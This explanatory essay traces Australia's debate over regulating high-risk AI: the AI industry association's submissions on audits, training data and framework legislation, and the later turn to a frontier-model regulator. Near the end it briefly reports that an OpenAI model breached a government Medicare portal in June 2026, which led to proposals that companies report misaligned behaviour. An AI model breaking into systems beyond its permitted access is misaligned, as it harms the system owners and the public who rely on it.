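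Five months earlier, the AIIA had advised businesses to audit their algorithms routinely and to involve "independent external auditors". The two positions are compatible, because a poor audit does less damage when a company can ignore it than when permission to sell a product depends on it. Still, if the AIIA found outside auditors useful enough to recommend, requiring them for the riskiest systems would not have been as premature as it suggested in its October submission.

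The Human Technology Institute thought self-assessment alone would not be enough. It suggested third-party auditors for most high-risk systems and a regulator for the riskiest. But it agreed with the AIIA that no Australian industry had mature AI auditing, and cited New York City as a warning. A 2021 law there requires impartial audits for bias in AI hiring tools, but companies sidestepped it or failed to publish poor results. This is a good reason to settle the standards before requiring audits, and also a reason not to rely on companies' own processes.

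CHOICE wrote that technology firms "should not be trusted to self-regulate responsibly". In its survey of 1,058 households in early 2024, 69% agreed that the government should have an independent third party assess the risks of AI products before release. The survey statement did not mention the cost of these assessments, so the result shows that people like the idea of outside checks, but not how much they would pay for them.

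The government now plans to require third-party evaluation of the most advanced ("frontier") models, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. The plan does not cover a company that sells a CV-screening tool unless that company also develops frontier models.

### Training data

The AIIA objected to disclosing training datasets, their sources and how companies collected them. It said this would expose trade secrets and would not show a deployer whether a model worked well for a particular purpose. It wanted the government to test the model's outputs instead.

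The department had proposed that companies disclose their data sources and that developers describe them to deployers. It had also written that this sharing of information between companies must take account of trade secrets, which meets part of the objection. A developer could perhaps say that it used licensed news archives from certain years without handing over the archives.

Testing outputs is probably the better way to find out whether a model performs well, but it cannot show whether the developer obtained the data lawfully. The Human Technology Institute cited Clearview AI, which trained a recognition tool on facial images it had collected from the web without people's consent. In 2021 Australia's Information Commissioner found that the company had breached privacy law, and then that the Australian Federal Police, which had used the tool, was responsible for its own compliance. The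 police could have tested the tool's accuracy thoroughly without discovering where the images came from. The institute therefore wanted developers to give information about training data at least to deployers, and ideally to the public.

Knowing about the training data can also improve the tests. If a hospital knows that a developer trained a diagnostic tool mostly on data from patients with lighter skin, it can start by testing the tool on patients with darker skin.

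### Developers, deployers and small firms

The AIIA wanted a clearer distinction between AI developers and deployers. It argued that the proposed definition of a deployer was broad enough to include end users, and that a deployer could become a developer if the model learned from its outputs. The department had written that the guardrails would not specifically apply to end users, but the AIIA was right that some end users fit the definition of a deployer. For example, a freelance designer who uses an image generator to make a client's logo is using AI to provide a service.

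In the short term, the AIIA preferred to divide responsibility through contracts and procurement rules. It recommended that the department map real supply chains, simulate how the guardrails would work in them, and then develop separate duties for model developers, application developers and deployers. The mapping was one of its most useful suggestions. Contracts are a weaker solution, because a small business often has to accept a large supplier's standard terms, and a job applicant rejected by the software is not a party to the contract.

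The Human Technology Institute focused on that applicant. It proposed a presumption that whoever is responsible for a decision is liable for it, even if AI made it. An employer could avoid liability by showing that the developer was responsible, but the applicant would not have to work out which company in the supply chain was at fault. The institute also wanted the law to require only "reasonable steps" to comply, giving deployers some protection.

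For small firms, the AIIA proposed lighter duties that would increase as a company grew, along with tax relief, legal help and public funding for testing and audits. It also wanted regulatory sandboxes, where businesses can try out AI systems in real conditions before they meet every rule. It cited the EU's requirement that each member state have a sandbox by August 2026, a deadline the EU has since moved to August 2027, according to the law firm VdA. Its other example was Singapore's AI Verify, which the AIIA itself had described in May as a testing framework and software toolkit. That might help a small firm, but it does not relieve the firm of any legal duty and is not really a sandbox in this sense.

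The Human Technology Institute agreed that small firms would need practical guidance and support, but noted that many of their everyday uses of AI, such as data entry and marketing, would probably not be high risk. It also pointed to the Privacy Act's existing exemption for small businesses, which leaves millions of Australians without protection from many privacy breaches. A start-up with five employees can sell a CV-screening tool to a thousand employers, so a company's size is a poor guide to how much harm its product can do.

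Because of these supply-chain problems, the AIIA argued that the government should avoid "a rush into legislation without proper implementation and learning". Four weeks earlier, Bush had called for the guardrails as quickly as possible. CHOICE also wanted them quickly, because it feared that Australia would fall behind both the technology and other countries' laws. The EU's experience gives the AIIA's caution some support. The EU legislated in 2024 but has since postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment and critical infrastructure, from August 2026 to December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

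## Whether Australia needs a new AI law

The AIIA wanted the government to build the guardrails into a narrow framework around existing laws and opposed a general AI Act. It argued that Australian law already covers most of the harms AI can cause, and that the EU's AI Act is a poor model. Both arguments have some force against a broad Act, but they don't show that existing law is enough. The government dropped the ten guardrails in late 2025 and now plans a new law for the developers of the most advanced models.

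### The three options

In its proposals paper, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources set out three ways to make the guardrails binding.

- **Option 1, sector by sector.** Each agency would review its own laws and add whatever guardrails they lacked. Businesses already know these laws. But a duty to test products before sale could go only into laws that allow such duties, as medical device law does, and a regulator short of money or expertise might leave the job undone.
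- **Option 2, framework legislation.** Parliament would pass one Act with a common definition of high risk and a common set of guardrails. These would bind nobody until other laws "activated" them by referring to them. Existing regulators would then enforce them with the penalties they already have.
- **Option 3, a standalone AI Act.** One law would impose the guardrails directly across the economy. An independent AI regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers, would enforce them where other regulators could not.

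If the guardrails required a bias test for software that screens job applications, under Option 3 the developer would have to run the test once the Act took effect. Under Option 2, the government would first have to get an existing law, such as employment law, amended to refer to the test. If that law covered only employers, the developer would still have no duty to test the software. The department acknowledged that many existing laws bind businesses that use AI but not those that develop it, and that a framework Act could reach no further than the laws amended to refer to it.

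### How the AIIA's framework could bind anyone

In October 2024 the AIIA chose Option 2, because common principles could apply everywhere while each sector set rules for its own risks. But it wanted the framework to be based on principles and outcomes "rather than explicit legislation", with the detail set out in technical standards. It also warned against "scope creep" that would turn Option 2 into Option 3.

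Although the AIIA called for a framework without legislation, it probably accepted that some legislation was needed, since in the same passage it asked for testing "requirements" and told the government to "enact" a regulatory body. On that reading, Parliament would legislate the outcome, for example that recruitment software must not discriminate, and standards would describe how to test for it. A framework with no legislation behind it would be voluntary, like the standard Australia already had, because a regulator cannot fine a company for ignoring a principle that no law requires it to follow.

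Australia's online safety law already works in a similar way. Industry bodies write codes for their part of the internet, and the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, can make a code enforceable by registering it. If a code falls short, the Commissioner can write a standard instead. The code for search engines, in force since March 2024, requires companies to take appropriate steps to stop AI-enabled search from returning child sexual abuse material. The Communications Alliance (2023), a telecommunications industry body that helped draft these codes, describes its mission as creating an environment in which industry can take the lead. Industry does lead the drafting, but it has a reason to draft well because the law lets the Commissioner reject a code.

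The AIIA had recommended similar "co-regulation" to the Senate inquiry in May 2024. Its example was Singapore's AI Verify, which companies use voluntarily, so the example did not show what would happen to a company that refused to take part.

Standards also have limits. The AIIA wanted Australia to align with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible and how it assesses the effects on people. A company can meet that standard and still sell a biased product, so the law would need product tests too. Relying on standards would not distinguish Australia much from Europe either, because Article 40 of the EU's Act lets companies show compliance by following recognised standards. Those standards arrived late, which was one reason the EU postponed its high-risk rules.

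The AIIA's request for a regulatory body also fits poorly with its choice of Option 2, which relied on existing regulators. The department had put a dedicated AI regulator in Option 3. However, the AIIA wrote "body or mechanism", so it may only have wanted someone to coordinate the existing regulators.

### What existing law covers

Much Australian law is technology neutral, meaning it governs conduct or harm whatever tool a company uses. A shop that misleads its customers breaks consumer law whether an employee or a chatbot wrote the advertisement. A separate AI rule for the same conduct could add paperwork without adding protection, and the two rules might conflict. The AIIA therefore wanted the government to identify gaps in existing law and fill only those.

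The AIIA told the Senate inquiry that the Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, and the law firms Gilbert + Tobin and King & Wood Mallesons considered the existing framework "already reasonably exhaustive". The Law Council of Australia (2023) opposed a comprehensive AI Act, but it also said the risks of AI justified a precautionary approach where existing laws were insufficient, including "new targeted legislation" where necessary and "not just a soft law approach". Gilbert + Tobin wrote that Australia's technology-neutral approach was "exposed to some potential gaps", partly because systems that learn may act in ways nobody intended. These sources support the AIIA's case against Option 3 much more than its claim that existing law is nearly complete.

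The department also objected that existing laws differ between sectors, so a developer selling the same model to a bank and a retailer may face different thresholds and penalties. Filling gaps one at a time could leave these differences in place.

The AIIA gave two examples of existing law being updated: Parliament had made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes without consent, and the government was amending the Privacy Act to make automated decisions more transparent. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* that the privacy amendments passed in late 2024 and that the new rules take effect on 10 December 2026. An organisation will have to explain in its privacy policy what kinds of significant decisions it makes with computer programs that use personal information. This follows the AIIA's approach of amending an existing law to fill a specific gap.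 The AIIA had also argued that updating existing laws is faster, but these rules take effect two years after Parliament passed them. They may help a rejected job applicant learn that software was involved, but they don't require anyone to test the software.

The AIIA overlooked part of the proposal when it complained that Option 3 would override such laws. The department planned to let a sector's law take precedence wherever that law met or exceeded the AI Act's standard, and suggested that medical devices could be excluded altogether. It also conceded that poor drafting would create a real risk of duplication. It took the idea of exclusions from the Canadian bill, which lapsed in January 2025, so they have not been tested in practice.

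### The Productivity Commission's test

The Productivity Commission's *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024) gave the AIIA's argument support from outside the industry. The Commission proposed that the government first ask whether existing law deals with a risk adequately and, if it doesn't, whether that law can be clarified or amended. The government would make new rules only if neither is enough and the benefits of new rules exceed their costs.

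On this test the Commission ruled out Option 3. It expected courts to struggle to apply an interpretation from one field, such as competition law, to another, such as healthcare. It was open to Option 2 if a framework proved more consistent and easier to amend than separate reforms. But it thought the benefits of uniformity might be overstated, since most businesses that use AI already have to follow several sets of rules. Where regulators lacked the money or skill to deal with AI, the Commission wanted the government to provide both before resorting to new legislation.

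The Commission also argued that the government should compare AI with what would happen without it, rather than with a world free of risk. If a diagnostic tool misses six cancers in a hundred in a region where doctors working alone miss nine, rejecting it because it makes mistakes would leave three more patients in every hundred undiagnosed. This is a good argument against treating every error as a reason to regulate. But a hospital can make the comparison only if someone has tested the tool, and a better average can hide worse results for one group of patients. The guardrail on testing would have helped produce the figures needed for the comparison.

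The Commission preferred to wait and deal with real risks from general-purpose models as they emerged. In August 2025, days after Bush left the AIIA, it advised the government in an interim report to pause work on the mandatory guardrails until the review of gaps in existing law was complete.

### The case against the EU AI Act

The AIIA used the EU's Act as its example of what Option 3 would mean. The department had written that Option 3 followed the Canadian bill more closely, so a fault in the EU's Act is not necessarily a fault in Option 3. The AIIA made three main criticisms.

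It argued that the EU's definition of AI is so broad that it covers Excel's auto-sum function, which takes an input, has an objective and produces an output. In May 2024 it acknowledged that the EU had tried to exclude such software by requiring that a system "infers" how to produce its output, but it found that word ambiguous. By October it was saying that the definition did cover auto-sum, "despite clarifications". In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines that put ordinary spreadsheet software outside the definition unless it has AI functions. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so some doubt remains about simple statistical programs. But even if a spreadsheet counted as AI, the heavy duties would apply only if someone used it for a high-risk purpose. The Australian department had proposed almost the same definition, which also uses the word "infers". If the EU's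 definition is too broad, a framework Act under Option 2 would be too broad as well.

The AIIA misstated the computing threshold it criticised. It told the senators that the EU's threshold for models with "systemic risk" was 10²⁵ operations *per second*, but the threshold is for the total number of operations used in training. A cluster of chips that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second would reach that total in about 116 days. A rate of 10²⁵ a second is far beyond any existing computer. The mistake is easy to make, because the department's glossary also defines "FLOPS" as operations per second, its usual meaning. The October submission leaves out "per second".

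The error does not affect the AIIA's main point that the threshold could become obsolete as developers learn to train capable models with less computation. The EU anticipated this, so the European Commission can change the threshold or classify a model below it as a systemic risk because of its test results or number of users. Exceeding the threshold creates a presumption that a model belongs in the category, which its developer can contest but must bear the cost of doing so.

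The AIIA's third criticism, about the burden of proof, concerned a different law, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. The directive lets a court presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, in certain circumstances, such as when the product breached mandatory safety rules or when its technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The AIIA wrote that claimants "no longer need to prove elements of their case". But a claimant who relies on complexity must still show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the company can rebut the presumption. A patient harmed by a diagnostic system, with no access to its code or data, may have no other realistic way to bring a case. The AIIA was right that such a rule could lead to more lawsuits, but Australia could adopt any of the three options without that rule.

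The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules supports the AIIA's position more strongly than any of these examples. It is a reason to prepare the standards first or to start with fewer duties, and this reasoning applies almost as much to a framework Act as to a standalone one.

### Disagreement in industry and in the Senate

Technology companies did not all share the AIIA's position. The law firm HSF Kramer (2023) reviewed a sample of submissions to the government's 2023 consultation and found general support for a risk-based approach but little agreement on the details. Atlassian, an Australian software company, favoured a mix of binding and voluntary rules. OpenAI encouraged voluntary commitments for now but also recommended registration and licensing requirements for future foundation models, a much heavier duty than the AIIA accepted a year later. National Australia Bank came closest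 to the AIIA, supporting AI-specific rules only where they closed a gap in existing law.

Companies that buy AI also have different interests from those that sell it. The company directors' institute, AICD (2024), agreed with the AIIA that guardrails should be consistent with privacy, data and cyber security duties. But it expected most Australian organisations to deploy or develop applications, and wanted the government to address their access to information about how systems were designed, trained and tested. The AIIA resisted some of that disclosure on behalf of suppliers.

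In November 2024 the Senate committee on adopting AI sided against the AIIA. It recommended dedicated legislation for high-risk AI across the whole economy, in line with Option 3, and wanted general-purpose models, such as large language models, listed as high-risk uses. Such a law would address the two weak points of Option 2, which does not reach developers directly and depends on amendments to other Acts. It would also cover the small, harmless models that the AIIA had reasonably wanted to leave out.

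The committee's Coalition members dissented. They accepted that AI threatened cyber security, intellectual property and democratic institutions, but wanted a policy that protected these without giving up the jobs and productivity AI could bring. Their priorities were closer to the AIIA's.

### From existing law to a frontier AI regulator

In November 2025, the Australian Government's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* announced a new body to evaluate emerging AI capabilities and share information about risks. In December, the government published a National AI Plan that relied on existing laws and regulators instead of the ten guardrails. By the time it formally answered the Senate committee in March 2026, it had taken a different course from the one the committee recommended.

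This was close to what the AIIA had asked for, but there is no evidence that the AIIA brought it about. The Productivity Commission had also given similar advice. The AIIA continued to comment on AI policy after Bush left, and in February 2026 it welcomed a South Australian discussion paper on a state AI strategy.

The government changed direction again in July 2026. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised a set of "Australian Standards for AI" in the media release *AI in Australia's interests*. These would be legislation, unlike ISO standards, which are voluntary. The Australian Computer Society's news article *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that the standards would cover the energy use of data centres and payment for Australian creative work. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would coordinate the design of the standards, according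 to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). A week later, ministers listed further priorities, including a digital duty of care, a second round of privacy reform and a framework for automated decisions by government (Fraser, 2026).

In September, after OpenAI reported the June breach of the Medicare portal, the government commissioned a review of how it handles such incidents. The review made 18 recommendations, and Albanese accepted them all on 10 November, Xinhua reported. One was to consider requiring AI companies to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, where a system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. Another was to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules.

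On the same day, Albanese announced the planned regulator and six duties for frontier AI companies. They would have to assess risks, secure their models throughout development and use, allow independent evaluation, and notify the government quickly of incidents. According to White, they would also have to keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks. Deccan Chronicle's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026) reported that the duties would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia.

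The plan resembles a small Option 3 in form, since it would bind developers directly and have its own regulator. It also fits part of the AIIA's argument, because it would fill a gap that an incident had exposed. But waiting for proof of a gap means somebody has to suffer the incident first. The 2024 guardrails might not have closed this gap either. The closest one required deployers to report failures to developers, but developers had no matching duty to tell the government when their own model broke into someone else's system.

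The government will also have to solve the problem the AIIA raised about the EU's threshold, because the legislation will need a way to identify the most advanced models. A computing limit would be easy to apply but could go out of date. A test of what models can do would match the risk more closely, but someone would have to run it on a model before knowing whether the law applied.

As of early December 2026, the frontier duties and the regulator are still proposals, and the digital duty of care and the second round of privacy reform are not yet law. In July the government expected to introduce legislation for its AI standards in early 2027, but EconoTimes reported in November that the government had set no date for the frontier bill. A company that sells high-risk AI in Australia must comply with existing consumer, discrimination, privacy and sector laws, and from 10 December its privacy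 policy may have to explain its automated decisions. It has no general duty to test the system for bias or have it certified before selling it.
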